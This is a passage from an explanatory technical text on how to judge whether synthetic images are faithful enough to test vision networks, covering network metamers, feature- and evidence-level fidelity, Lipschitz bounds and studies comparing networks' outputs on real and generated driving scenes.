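Brightness is only one example. An image with 150,528 values can change in 150,528 independent directions, and only one of them, the direction of the weights, affects this score. An error at right angles to that direction, however large, does not change the score.

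The car's margin also means that the errors don't have to cancel exactly. If each error is 0.3 in size and has a random sign, the score typically shifts by

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times 0.3 \approx 0.12,$$

and the scorer loses the car in only about one image in 200. A small bias is enough to spoil this, though. The car disappears if 50.4% of the errors push the score down, whereas at 30 dB it took 53%. A low PSNR therefore does not rule out a faithful test, but it leaves very little room for errors that lean in one direction.

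### Invariance in deep networks

A network is invariant to a change in the image if its response stays the same. The scorer above is invariant to overall brightness. Deep networks acquire many invariances in training, because a car detector has to find red cars and blue cars, in sun and in shade. Their layers also discard information. One common step replaces every negative activation with zero, and another keeps only the largest activation in each small region. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that when information flows only forward, later layers cannot recover a difference that an earlier layer has removed. Invariance can therefore only grow or stay the same from one layer to the next.

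To see how far these invariances extend, Feather and colleagues borrowed an idea from the study of colour vision. Metamers, in the definition given by *MAME*, are inputs that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. A computer screen relies on them when it mixes red and green light to produce a yellow that the eye cannot tell from light of a single yellow wavelength. Feather and colleagues made metamers for neural networks as follows:

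1. They chose a photograph and a layer of the network, and recorded the layer's activations.
2. They started a second image as white noise.
3. They adjusted its pixels step by step, with the network unchanged, to bring its activations closer to the recorded ones.
4. They accepted the result only if the two sets of activations matched far better than those of randomly paired images, and if the network gave both images the same label.

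The match was usually very good, with correlations close to 1. Volunteers then sorted the metamers of ten image-recognition networks into 16 categories. They did worse on metamers from later layers and were close to guessing on those from the latest layers. Many of those images looked like noise, though the network still gave them the label of the original photograph.

Metamers from late layers therefore have output-level fidelity, and feature-level fidelity at the chosen layer, but look almost nothing like the photograph. They are the reverse of adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to the pixels changes the output. Both come from a deliberate search, so neither shows how often an ordinary simulator produces such images.

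*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) later found that networks are invariant to larger image changes than metamers suggest. Its search method, which needs no access to the network's gradients, found invariant images that were much further from the reference photograph than metamers were, at every depth of the network.

Many of these invariances are specific to a single network. Feather and colleagues found that people were worst at recognising the metamers that other networks also failed to recognise, and concluded that each network has its own invariances beyond those its task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. When the optimisation switched between several networks every few steps, so that each image had to be a metamer for all of them, even the late-layer metamers could look natural and recognisable. According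 to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), training on adversarial examples also made metamers more recognisable to people, more so than any other change Feather and colleagues tried, although it did not close the gap.

An engineer who retrains the network or uses the same images to compare several networks therefore cannot assume that an earlier match still holds. The more networks an image is used to test, the more closely it probably has to resemble the real scene.

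### Do results carry over from plainly synthetic images?

Evidence about ordinary generators has to come from running the same network on real and synthetic images and comparing the results. Two experiments from 2021 used generators that are now old, but they remain useful because they made this comparison so carefully.

In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) used the generator vid2vid to create new video frames from only the label masks of 500 Cityscapes street images. The masks record the class of every pixel, so each synthetic frame had the road, cars and people in the same places as the original, but vid2vid made up their appearance. The team then tested a segmentation network, trained on real Cityscapes images, on both versions.

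They scored the network by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. For cars and for people, the scores on real and synthetic frames correlated at about 0.7. If the network outlined the cars badly in a real frame, it tended to do so in the matching synthetic frame too. Some of this correlation may come from the shared masks, since small, distant cars are hard to outline however they look. Averaged over all classes, the correlation per image was only 0.40. It was 0.46 on a larger set of 15,000 frames, for which other networks had predicted the masks.

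Rosenzweig and colleagues also trained a program to classify whether the network had been given a real or a synthetic frame. Its only inputs were 35 measurements of each region in the network's output, such as the region's size and how uncertain the network was along its edge. The program distinguished the two easily, and on average it did even better when given only the regions that the network had got completely wrong. The synthetic frames were thus a fair guide to which scenes the network would handle poorly, but a less reliable guide to the mistakes it would make in them.

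In the other experiment, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) compared renderings with photographs of real versions of the same scenes. Their paper, *3DB*, presents a program that renders an object in many positions and settings and searches for those in which a network fails. They tested a ResNet-18 image classifier on household objects in a virtual copy of a studio. For each object, they picked five renderings that the network classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then recreated these scenes in the real studio, using a phone app that overlaid the rendering on the camera view to help them position the object. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

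Using equal numbers of successes and failures was important because results can easily agree by chance. If a network is right on 95% of photographs and 95% of renderings, and the results are independent, they will agree for $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the pairs. With five successes and five failures per object, independent results would agree only half the time, so 85% agreement is good evidence that the failures carried over. Agreement was weaker for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, perhaps because the renderer did not reproduce their surfaces well enough.

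The results for a coffee mug show why matched photographs are needed. In simple poses on a white background, the network recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the photographs of mugs in ImageNet. That mug may have been hard for the network to recognise even without a fault in the renderer, because it was among the objects for which the studio photographs agreed better with the renderings.

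A newer, similar method has not been checked in this way. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) varies lighting, viewpoint, background and other factors according to a statistical plan, so that a few images can reveal which factors affect the network's errors. The method found weaknesses that Sarkar had deliberately trained into the networks. However, all the images came from simple drawing programs, so the experiments cannot show whether such a diagnosis would hold for photographs.

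### When only the ranking has to carry over

Some recent studies use synthetic images to find which of several networks is best. For this, the networks must rank in the same order on synthetic images as on real ones, but they need not give the same result on each image. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats the correct ranking as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark and does not require the accuracy scores to match.

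In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) report one case in which systems ranked in the same order on synthetic and real pictures, and one in which they did not. In the first, they used an image generator to add debris to real drone pictures of roads, then tested four vision-language systems on 200 of these pictures and on 76 real pictures of debris. All four scored lower on the synthetic pictures, but their order was the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each set, while the order of the other three was less certain.

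The errors were much less similar between real and synthetic pictures. One system, Rex-Omni, made 1.9 false detections per real picture and 10.2 per synthetic picture. The synthetic pictures were good enough for choosing the best system, but anyone using them to look for faults in Rex-Omni would have found many that rarely occur in real pictures.

In the second case, four detectors of people and vehicles all scored higher on synthetic drone images than on real ones, and Faster R-CNN dropped from first place to last. This comparison is hard to interpret because the 446 synthetic images came from a different generator, and they didn't show the same kinds of scenes as the 1,610 real images. The change in ranking may therefore have little to do with how realistic the synthetic images were.

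Other results support the same conclusion as the debris case. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models agreed less with people's descriptions of synthetic street scenes than of photographs, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares the accuracy of segmentation networks on artificially damaged images and on real photographs taken in bad weather. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels.

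Synthetic pictures can also be informative even when a network easily distinguishes them from real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* reports such a case, in which error on generated pictures at least indicated the direction of the error on real ones. The result is for networks trained on generated pictures, so it may not hold for networks trained on photographs.

Sometimes, though, visibly synthetic images fail as tests. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) reports testing VGG16, a classifier trained on photographs, on pictures of cats and dogs. The right answer was among its top three guesses for 83.4% of the real pictures but only 14.7% of the synthetic ones. For a second network, MobileNetV3-small, the figures were 88.3% and 15.3%. A test on these synthetic pictures would have greatly underestimated how well both networks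 recognize real cats and dogs.

### A poor image with better agreement on one output

Worse images can even go with better agreement. Safaei and colleagues found an example in their 2026 study, which compared ten image generators. They ran a steering network and a network that marks the drivable area on 96 real KITTI images and on each generator's version of the same scenes. The example is Generator 05, which produced very poor images. Its training included a loss meant to preserve the evidence used by the steering network, while the baseline generator was trained without such guidance.

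| | Baseline | Generator 05 |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, compared with the Virtual KITTI 2 image | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| PSNR, compared with the Virtual KITTI 2 image | 16.7 dB | 8.6 dB |
| Drivable area, IoU with the output on the real image | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Steering agreement with the output on the real image | 0.36 | 0.25 |

A steering agreement of 1 means that the network steered identically on both images. Generator 05 is clearly better than the baseline when judged by drivable area but worse when judged by steering, even though its training targeted steering. Both results come from the same images, so a single score for image quality could not have predicted both.

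Safaei and colleagues computed SSIM and PSNR against the rendered Virtual KITTI 2 image that the generator was supposed to produce, but they computed agreement against the network's output on the real KITTI photograph. The low SSIM therefore shows that generator 05's image did not closely match its rendered target, but the scores don't measure how far the image was from the photograph. That distance is probably large, since the rendered image and the photograph show the same scene.

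Generator 05's higher drivable-area agreement also does not make it a good choice for testing the drivable-area network. Safaei and colleagues classify it as a failed generator, along with the two others whose training targeted steering. All three had higher drivable-area agreement than the baseline but lower steering agreement. One reason may be that the road usually fills the lower middle of a KITTI image, so a network that marked roughly that region whenever the picture was unclear would often overlap with the right answer. For example, if the real output and this default region each cover 30% of the image and share 22%, the IoU is $22/(30 + 30 - 22) = 0.58$, even though the default region contains no information about the particular street. Safaei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

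### Why the match has to be measured

Nobody has a list of the changes that a given network ignores. The list would differ between networks, as the metamers show, and between tasks, as the results for steering and drivable area suggest. An engineer therefore cannot tell just by looking at a rendering whether its wrong textures matter. The engineer has to run the network under test on matched pairs, or at least on comparable real and synthetic scenes, and compare the results.

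Even then, the result may hold only for the conditions in which it was measured. *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker* (2025) tests whether simulated images of eyes can predict how blur, brightness and noise affect networks that estimate where a person is looking. In most conditions they could, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.98. But when the images were noisy and five times as bright as normal, the correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.12. Checks at normal and twice normal brightness would not have revealed this drop.

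## Feature-level fidelity: the same internal activity and the same evidence

An engineer who runs a network on a matched pair can compare its activations as well as its outputs. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Feature-level fidelity measures how similar they are for the two images. Cheng and colleagues regard similar activations as a hint that the network reached both outputs by the same mechanism.

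Their definition, which they call latent-feature fidelity, uses $f^l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ in a network with $L$ layers. The user chooses a distance $D_{lf}$, a tolerance $\varepsilon_{lf}$ and a set of layers $\mathcal{L} \subseteq \{1, \ldots, L-1\}$. A synthetic image $x^s$ has latent-feature fidelity if

$$\exists\, \tilde{x} \in RW(sd): \quad D_{lf}(f^l(x^s), f^l(\tilde{x})) \le \varepsilon_{lf} \quad \text{for every } l \in \mathcal{L}.$$

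A synthetic image qualifies only if its activations match those of the same photograph in every chosen layer, rather than one photograph in the early layers and another in the late layers.

### Layers, distance and tolerance

The result depends heavily on the choice of layers. Early layers hold most of the pixel detail, so matching them is nearly as demanding as matching pixels. The last layers hold little beyond what is needed to compute the output, so a match there is close to output-level fidelity. Safaei and colleagues (2025) used the fifth convolutional layer of a steering network and the last stage before the decoder in a network that marks the road, because they expected these layers to represent the content of the scene.

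The distance is harder to choose than for pixels, because activations have no natural unit. Many networks replace negative activations with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but makes every distance measured in the first of these layers ten times larger. A tolerance of 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted unless the engineer states how the activations were scaled.

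The cosine distance avoids this problem by comparing only the direction of the two lists of activations, but it ignores their overall strength. If every activation in the last hidden layer is twice as strong on the synthetic image, the cosine distance is zero, yet a linear output layer without an offset would produce twice the steering angle.

Real images could provide a sensible tolerance. Safaei and colleagues suggest this for their own thresholds, by measuring the distances between matched real images and taking the 95th percentile. A synthetic image within that tolerance is about as close to the photograph as a second photograph would be.

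A close pixel match does not guarantee similar activations. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning (2019)* describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that alters a photograph within a small limit per pixel. The altered image still looks like the original, but a chosen hidden layer responds to it much as it does to a different photograph.

### When close features guarantee close outputs

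Close activations do not guarantee close outputs either, as Cheng and colleagues point out, because the remaining layers can amplify a small difference. A guarantee needs a limit on this amplification. Let $h$ be the part of the network after layer $l$, so that $f(x) = h(f^l(x))$. It is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\lVert h(u) - h(v) \rVert \le K \lVert u - v \rVert \quad \text{for all } u, v.$$

Now set $u = f^l(x^s)$ and $v = f^l(\tilde{x})$. If the activations are within $\varepsilon_{lf}$ of each other, then

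$$\lVert f(x^s) - f(\tilde{x}) \rVert \le K \lVert f^l(x^s) - f^l(\tilde{x}) \rVert \le K\varepsilon_{lf}.$$

The output gap is at most $K$ times the feature gap.

For example, suppose the last layer of a car detector computes a weighted sum of 512 activations, with every weight equal to 0.02 or −0.02. For a weighted sum, $K$ is the length of the weight vector, here $0.02 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 0.45$. In the braking scene, suppose the near car scores 0.3 above the detection threshold in the photograph. If the synthetic image's activations are within a distance of 0.5 from the photograph's, the score shifts by at most 0.23, and the detector still finds the car. At a distance of 1, the score could shift by 0.45, so the detector is no longer guaranteed to find the car.

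Many real detectors have connections that carry early activations around the compared layer. The output then depends on more than that layer, so the engineer has to include the bypassing activations in the comparison. Detectors also usually discard boxes whose score is below a threshold. A tiny change in score can therefore remove a whole box, so no finite $K$ holds for this step, and the bound applies only to the scores before thresholding.

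The larger difficulty is finding $K$. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, note that computing the smallest valid $K$ exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays practical as networks grow. It is easier to bound each layer and multiply the bounds. For ResNet-50, a classifier with 50 layers, this product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest slope they measured on images. Overestimating each layer by a factor of just over six is enough to produce such a gap. For standard vision transformers, a newer type of network, no finite upper bound exists.

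Better bounds exist for small networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports bounds that almost equal the true constant for networks that read handwritten digits. For large networks, Khromov and Singh argue that the slope measured on images is much closer to the true constant than the product is. When they searched for steeper slopes by mixing the 1,000 images with the highest slopes, the slopes did not double. An engineer could use the measured slope as a rough guide to how much a feature gap matters, but it is not a guarantee, because only a true upper bound can certify anything (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020, *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*).

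These figures are for whole networks, but a test needs $K$ only for the layers after the compared one. Comparing a late layer keeps $K$ small and easy to compute. But the engineer then learns little that they couldn't learn from the output, which running the network produces anyway. The Lipschitz condition therefore explains how the two levels are related, but it rarely makes a measurement unnecessary.

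### The tested network's features or a generic network's

LPIPS and FID also compare features, but they take them from a network other than the one being tested, so they do not measure feature-level fidelity. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics (2025)* lists other such scores for sets of images. Newer work often replaces FID's classifier with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photographs to produce general-purpose features.

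The difference matters because networks discard different information, as the metamer experiments showed. Two images can be far apart in DINOv2's features because the texture of the trees differs, even if the braking network discards that texture in its second layer. A generic network may also discard a faint pattern that affects the tested network, which is more dangerous.

Generic features still have a practical advantage, because engineers can use them without access to the internals of the system under test, which a supplier may not provide. They can also predict behaviour fairly well. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving? (2024)* compares four scores with the agreement between a detector's results on rendered driving scenes and its results on the real images. All four were related to the agreement, and the two that use generic features, LPIPS and FID, had the strongest correlations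 and the fewest outliers.

That result counts against the case for using the tested network's own features, but it has limits. The comparison averaged results over whole driving sequences and included views from a camera moved sideways, which greatly degrades the rendering. When image quality varies that widely, a coarse score can rank the sequences correctly and still fail to identify the individual image on which the detector goes wrong. None of the four scores measured distance in the detector's own features, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of feature predicts better.

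Recent simulator papers tend to report both feature distances and detector results. *ZYT-World (2026)* reports a distance in DINOv2 features and how well a fixed detector's boxes on generated video match those on the real video. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real (2026)* likewise tests its generated frames with detectors trained on real images.

*REALM (2025)*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, compares a robot-control model's attention maps on real and simulated video frames. These maps record how strongly the model weights each part of the image when it combines information. The researchers used them to separate the visual difference between simulation and reality from differences in how the simulated arm moves.

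### Activations that do not affect the decision

Even in the tested network, many activations have little or no effect on a particular output. Safaei and colleagues (2025) object that latent-feature fidelity counts these together with the activations that do affect it.

A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations and the output is the sum of only ten of them, each weighted by 0.1. One synthetic image changes the 990 unused activations by 1 each. Its distance from the photograph is $\sqrt{990} \approx 31$, but the output does not change. Another image raises the ten used activations by 1 each. Its distance is only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, but the output rises by 1. An engineer who chose the image with the smaller distance would therefore choose the one that changes the output.

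The opposite error is also possible, because two images can produce similar activations overall and the same output even when the network relies on different parts of the scene. Suppose the network correctly detects the near car in both images of the braking scene. In the photograph it relies on the car's rear lights, but in the synthetic image it relies on a black shadow under the car, which the generator draws too sharply.

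The difference does not affect the verdict on this one scene, since the test predicted the output correctly, but it matters when the engineer changes the scene. If dirt covers the rear lights, the network would miss the car on the road but still find it in the simulation by its shadow, so the test would miss a real failure. If cloud removes the shadow, the network could miss the car only in the simulation, which would be a false alarm. Matching evidence is therefore most useful when engineers want to extend a result from one matched pair to variations that nobody has photographed.

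### Decisive-feature fidelity, step by step

Safaei and colleagues proposed decisive-feature fidelity to detect such cases. It compares two evidence maps, which mark the parts of each image where a change would most easily move the output. An explanation method $H$, a program that estimates what drives a network's output, produces the maps. A synthetic image passes if

$$D\big(H(f(x^s)), H(f(\tilde{x}))\big) \le \varepsilon_{\text{dff}}.$$

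To pass their full test, a synthetic image must also have input-level and output-level fidelity to the same photograph. They leave out latent-feature fidelity because they consider the evidence a more specific check.

The version in their 2026 study of ten generators works as follows:

1. Reduce the network's output to a single number $s(x)$. For a steering network this is the steering value, and for a network that marks the road it is the average probability of "road" over the image.
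2. Set a target $s_{\text{tgt}}$ that differs from $s(x)$ by 0.1.
3. Start from a copy $x'$ of the image and adjust its pixels in 60 or 80 small steps to reduce

$$(s(x') - s_{\text{tgt}})^2 + w\,\text{mean}|x' - x| + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x').$$

The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the second keeps the changes small. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises speckle.

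4. Of all the versions produced on the way, keep those that moved the output by at least 0.08, and pick the one with the smallest average pixel change. If no version moved it that far, take the one that moved it furthest.
5. Record how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colours. This is the evidence map.
6. Average the map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, so that tiny shifts in position do not count.
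7. Repeat the search for the other image of the pair, and take the mean squared difference between the two grids.

If evidence of strength 0.1 disappears from four cells and appears in four others, eight of the 256 cells differ, and the distance is $8 \times 0.1^2 / 256 \approx 3 \times 10^{-4}$. The study's average distances for the steering network are about this size.

The 2025 paper instead searched for the smallest mask of pixels that changes the output when a learned model fills the masked area with other content, and averaged the masks from several random starts. In the example it presents, distances run from about 0.2 to 0.7, around a thousand times larger than the other paper's, so a threshold from one paper is useless in the other. Distances of 0.5 and above are also puzzling, because if masks have values from 0 to 1 and each covers a tenth of the image, their mean squared difference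 cannot exceed 0.2. Either the masks were not small or the researchers rescaled them before comparing them.

Both searches find where a change would alter the output, which may not be exactly what produced it. For example, to raise the average probability of "road", the search might make the pavement look more like asphalt, even though the pavement contributed nothing to the road that the network had marked. Safaei and colleagues therefore describe their maps as an approximation for diagnosis, not as proof of a cause.

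For most of their results, Safaei and colleagues set the thresholds at the 90th and 95th percentiles of the distances between real and synthetic images in a calibration set, so 90% or 95% of that set passes however poor the generator is. A pass then means that an image is no worse than most of the generator's other images. Thresholds based on the distances between matched real images, which the same paper suggests, would be stricter.

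### Evidence by class of object

A simulator developer can learn little about what to repair from the difference between two grids. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups the evidence by what each part of the image shows. A separate segmentation network labels every pixel with one of 19 classes, such as road, building, car or sky. *C-DFF* then averages the evidence over the grid cells in each class. Each image gets a list of 19 averages, and the distance between two images is the mean squared difference between their lists.

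For example, if the road fills 100 cells in both images and its total evidence is 2.0 in the photograph but 1.0 in the synthetic image, its average evidence per cell falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The road has less influence on the network's output in the simulation, so the developer would look at how the simulator draws asphalt.

On Virtual KITTI 2, the steering network's evidence shifted most towards terrain (+0.0097), walls (+0.0094) and sky (+0.0076), and away from traffic signs (−0.0090) and trucks (−0.0062). A steering network reacting more to the sky in simulation is a fault worth finding. The lane-line network's evidence also shifted towards walls and sky, but only by about 0.002.

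The segmentation network can introduce errors, particularly if it labels synthetic images less accurately than real ones. Virtual KITTI 2 includes correct labels, so Safaei and colleagues could repeat the calculation for the synthetic images using those labels, but they had no correct labels for the photographs. Small objects are also a problem because a pedestrian may fill only one or two of the 256 cells.

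The faults also depend on the generator. In the study of ten generators, poles and terrain received less weight on average. On the Virtual KITTI 2 images, however, terrain had gained the most weight for steering, and poles had gained weight for the drivable-area network. Both results may be correct because the images came from different sources, but a developer can't reuse one simulator's list of faults for another.

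### Does matching output go with matching evidence?

Evidence maps are needed only if outputs can match when the evidence doesn't, or the reverse, so both of the larger studies measured how the two kinds of match are related. They used the same three networks: a steering network and the two parts of the driving network YOLOP that mark the drivable area and the lane lines.

In their 2025 paper, accepted at the 2026 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, Safaei and colleagues used the 2,126 matched pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. They set thresholds on 1,701 pairs and reported results on the other 425. In their 2026 study, submitted for publication but not yet through peer review, they used 96 photographs and ten generated versions of each. They also tested 60 pairs from two further scenes that the generators had not been trained on.

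The table gives the rank correlation between output agreement and evidence distance, with 95% intervals in brackets. Higher agreement and lower distance both indicate a closer match, so a value of −1 would mean that the pairs with the best-matching outputs also had the best-matching evidence. A value of 0 means that how well a pair's outputs match doesn't help predict how well its evidence matches.

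| Network | 2025 paper, held-back pairs | 2026 study, 96 photographs | 2026 study, two further scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.21 (−0.40 to −0.01) | +0.22 (+0.10 to +0.34) | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.09 (−0.28 to +0.11) | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | +0.13 (−0.08 to +0.33) | −0.09 (−0.19 to +0.02) | −0.02 |

All nine values are weak. For steering, the sign changes in the 96-photograph benchmark, where better output agreement went with slightly worse agreement of the evidence. The three failed generators, including Generator 05, do not explain this, because the steering correlation was +0.29 without them.

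The effective sample sizes are smaller than the raw counts. The 2025 paper has 425 pairs, but its intervals are about as wide as 100 independent pairs would give, possibly because neighbouring frames of a drive show almost the same street. The later study's 96 photographs come from only three scenes, with 54 from one scene.

The 2026 study also tested whether a measure that needs less computation could replace the evidence maps. For each network tested, the cosine distance between the network's own activations had an absolute correlation of at most 0.20 with the evidence distance, and LPIPS had one of at most 0.22. The usual feature-level comparison therefore does not capture what the evidence distance measures.

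Safaei and colleagues then counted the cases that concern them most, in which an image appears faithful but the evidence differs. They ranked all 2,880 combinations of 96 photographs, ten generators and three networks by apparent fidelity, which combines SSIM and output agreement, and by how much the evidence differed. Of these, 426 (14.8%) ranked high on both.

If the two rankings were unrelated, 13.5% of all cases, or about 389, would still rank high on both, so only some 37 of the 426 cases are in excess of chance. The researchers report that this excess is statistically significant, but the ten versions of one photograph are not independent, and the test may overstate the significance if it treated them as independent. Because the rule uses ranks, it would also pick out cases from an excellent generator, whose worst images still rank last. The 426 cases are therefore worth inspecting,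 but they have not been shown to be failures.

### A network with a planted cue

Random numbers would also correlate weakly with output agreement, so Safaei and colleagues built a case with a known correct answer to show that the evidence distance responds to a real change in evidence.

They retrained two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch in the top left corner, covering 4.9% of the frame. For one copy, the brightness of the patch encoded the correct steering value and the road gave no useful information, so the copy learned to steer by the patch. For the other, the patch was uninformative, so the copy had to keep using the road. Checks confirmed that the retraining worked. The first copy's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the patch and hardly changed when the road did.

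The team then took 60 new frames and set each patch to the value that the original network predicted. Both copies now agreed with the original equally well (an agreement score of 0.66 each), so comparing outputs could not identify which copy was steering by the patch, but comparing evidence maps could. In the copy that used the patch, the patch contained 3.5 times as much evidence as its area would receive by chance, against 0.9 times in the original and 0.7 times in the copy that used the road. The evidence distance from the original was 2.1 times as large for the patch copy as for the road copy ($4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ against $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$).

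This is the best evidence that the method measures something real, but the maps are blurry. If the patch covers 4.9% of the frame and holds 3.5 times its share of the evidence, it holds about 17% of the total. The other 83% lies elsewhere, even though the network had almost stopped reacting to anything but the patch. The road copy steered for the right reason, yet its distance from the original was still $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$. For steering, the best of the ten generators averages $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ and the worst $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The generators' distances compare one network on two images, while the road copy's compares two networks on one image, so they are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that a typical generator's distance is not far above what the method reports when the kind of evidence has stayed the same.

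The experiment also changes the network and keeps the image fixed, whereas a synthetic test changes the image and keeps the network fixed. When the researchers tried to plant a misleading cue in the synthetic images, the evidence distance did not change significantly. They attribute this to their simplified search, which may be right, but the distance has still not been shown to work in the case closest to actual testing. A planted-cue control for the two YOLOP networks did not work either.

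### How far to trust the explanation method

The maps are fairly repeatable. When Safaei and colleagues restarted the search from slightly different images, the rank correlation between the resulting maps was 0.82 for steering and above 0.9 for the other two networks. They tested this on only six frames, however. Changing the grid to 8, 24 or 32 cells per side also made little difference to the main result.

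Repeatable maps can still be wrong. In a standard check, the researchers replaced the steering network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. If the maps showed only what the network had learned, they should then have lost all resemblance to the originals. Their rank correlation with the originals fell only to 0.56, so part of each map reflects the image or the network's architecture.

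The search for steering evidence also often missed its target in the concept-level experiments. Safaei and colleagues tried to push the output 0.1 past the decision point, and counted a search as converged if it ended within 0.08 of that target. In 50 runs, the median distance from the target was 0.40 for steering, compared with less than 0.01 for the other two networks. Many of the steering maps therefore show changes that did not move the output as intended, and the class shifts for steering, including the one towards the sky, are based on such maps.

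The most serious weakness is that the results can depend on the explanation method. The team repeated the analysis with a second method that uses the gradient, which is how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. On the two further scenes, the rank correlation between the two methods' evidence distances was 0.87 for the drivable-area network but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. For those two networks, an engineer who switched methods would get an almost unrelated list of suspicious images.

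### New information or noise?

Safaei and colleagues interpret the weak correlations with output as a sign that the evidence maps add information. Noise would also weaken the correlations, and the agreement between the two explanation methods allows a rough estimate of how much. If both methods measure the same quantity equally well, with independent errors, and the correlation between them is $r$, then neither can have a correlation above about $\sqrt{r}$ with anything else.

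This limit is $\sqrt{0.13} \approx 0.36$ for steering and $\sqrt{0.11} \approx 0.33$ for lane lines. The study could not have found a stronger correlation even if output and evidence were perfectly related. The observed +0.22 for steering could therefore come from a true correlation of about 0.6, which would have the wrong sign for a measure of fidelity. For these two networks, we can learn little from the weak correlations about whether matching outputs come from matching evidence.

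The drivable-area network is the better case. Its limit is $\sqrt{0.87} \approx 0.93$, so noise of this kind can't explain a correlation of only −0.14. For this network, output agreement and evidence distance do seem to measure different things. But the distance depends mostly on the total strength of the two maps, and less on where the evidence lies. The two explanation methods may agree because both reflect how easily the network's output changes on a given image. A difference in sensitivity is useful to know about, but the measure was motivated by shifts in the location of evidence, such as from rear lights to a shadow. Safaei and colleagues did find that the weak relation to output persisted when they compared only the location of the evidence, but they did not report whether the two explanation methods also agree on location.

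It is also possible that the two methods measure different things, one the effect of tiny changes and the other the smallest change that moves the output by a set amount. Low agreement would then not be noise, but there would be no single set of evidence for an image to match.

Safaei and colleagues recommend using the measure to screen images, after which people examine the cases where the outputs match but the evidence does not. The measure takes about a second per image and network on one graphics card. A large distance is a reason to inspect an image, but the simulation may still be unsafe to rely on when the distance is small. Given the disagreement between methods, this limited use is easier to defend for the drivable-area network than for steering or lane lines.

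A more direct check, which needs no explanation method, would be to cover the near car's rear lights in both the photograph and the synthetic image and see whether the network's output changes by the same amount. If large evidence distances predicted unequal changes, engineers could learn from them how the network behaves when the scene varies, which is the reason for measuring them. None of the three papers reports this test.

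## Output-level fidelity: the same predictions and the same errors

Engineers can compare outputs without access to the inside of a network, because they only have to run it on both images. Output-level fidelity requires the two outputs to be close. Cheng and colleagues define it with a distance $D_{out}$ between outputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon_{out}$. A synthetic image $x^s$ has output-level fidelity for the network $f$ if

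$$\exists\, \tilde{x} \in RW(sd): \quad D_{out}(f(x^s), f(\tilde{x})) \le \varepsilon_{out}.$$

The formula depends on $f$, so a result applies to only one network and no longer holds once its developers retrain it. Because the formula does not include the correct answer, a synthetic image passes if the network overlooks the near car in both the real and synthetic images of the braking scene. It should pass, since it has reproduced the network's error. It also passes if the network reaches the same output from different evidence, such as rear lights in one image and a shadow in the other.

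Cheng and colleagues note that their definition is one-sided, because it requires a real counterpart for every synthetic output but not the reverse. Unless the engineer uses matched pairs, a generator that produces only cars that are easy for the network can therefore pass on every image, while the test misses every failure that occurs on real images.

### Measuring the distance between two outputs

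For a steering network, the obvious distance is the difference between the two angles. Safaei and colleagues (2025) convert this difference into a score, $\exp(-5\,|\theta_r - \theta_s|)$, where the angles are in radians and identical angles score 1. They set the cut-off for output similarity at 0.7, which allows a difference of up to 0.071 radians, or 4.1°.

How strict that is depends on whether the network predicts the angle of the front wheels or of the steering wheel. A 4.1° error at the front wheels puts a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase about 1.3 m to the side after 10 m. If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, the same error at the steering wheel puts the car only 9 cm to the side.

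For a network that marks regions, Safaei and colleagues use the IoU of the two predicted masks, with the same cut-off. Because IoU depends on area, it can stay high when the masks differ in a small but important region. For example, a network might mark 30% of the photograph as drivable, and in the synthetic image mark the same region plus the 0.1% of the frame where a distant pedestrian stands. The IoU would be $30/30.1 = 0.997$.

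A detector returns a list of boxes, so the engineer first has to decide which boxes correspond:

1. Discard every box whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.5.
2. Pair up boxes of the same class that overlap by at least a set IoU.
3. Count the boxes that have no partner.

With an IoU threshold of 0.7, two boxes of equal size still count as a pair if one is shifted sideways by 17% of its width.

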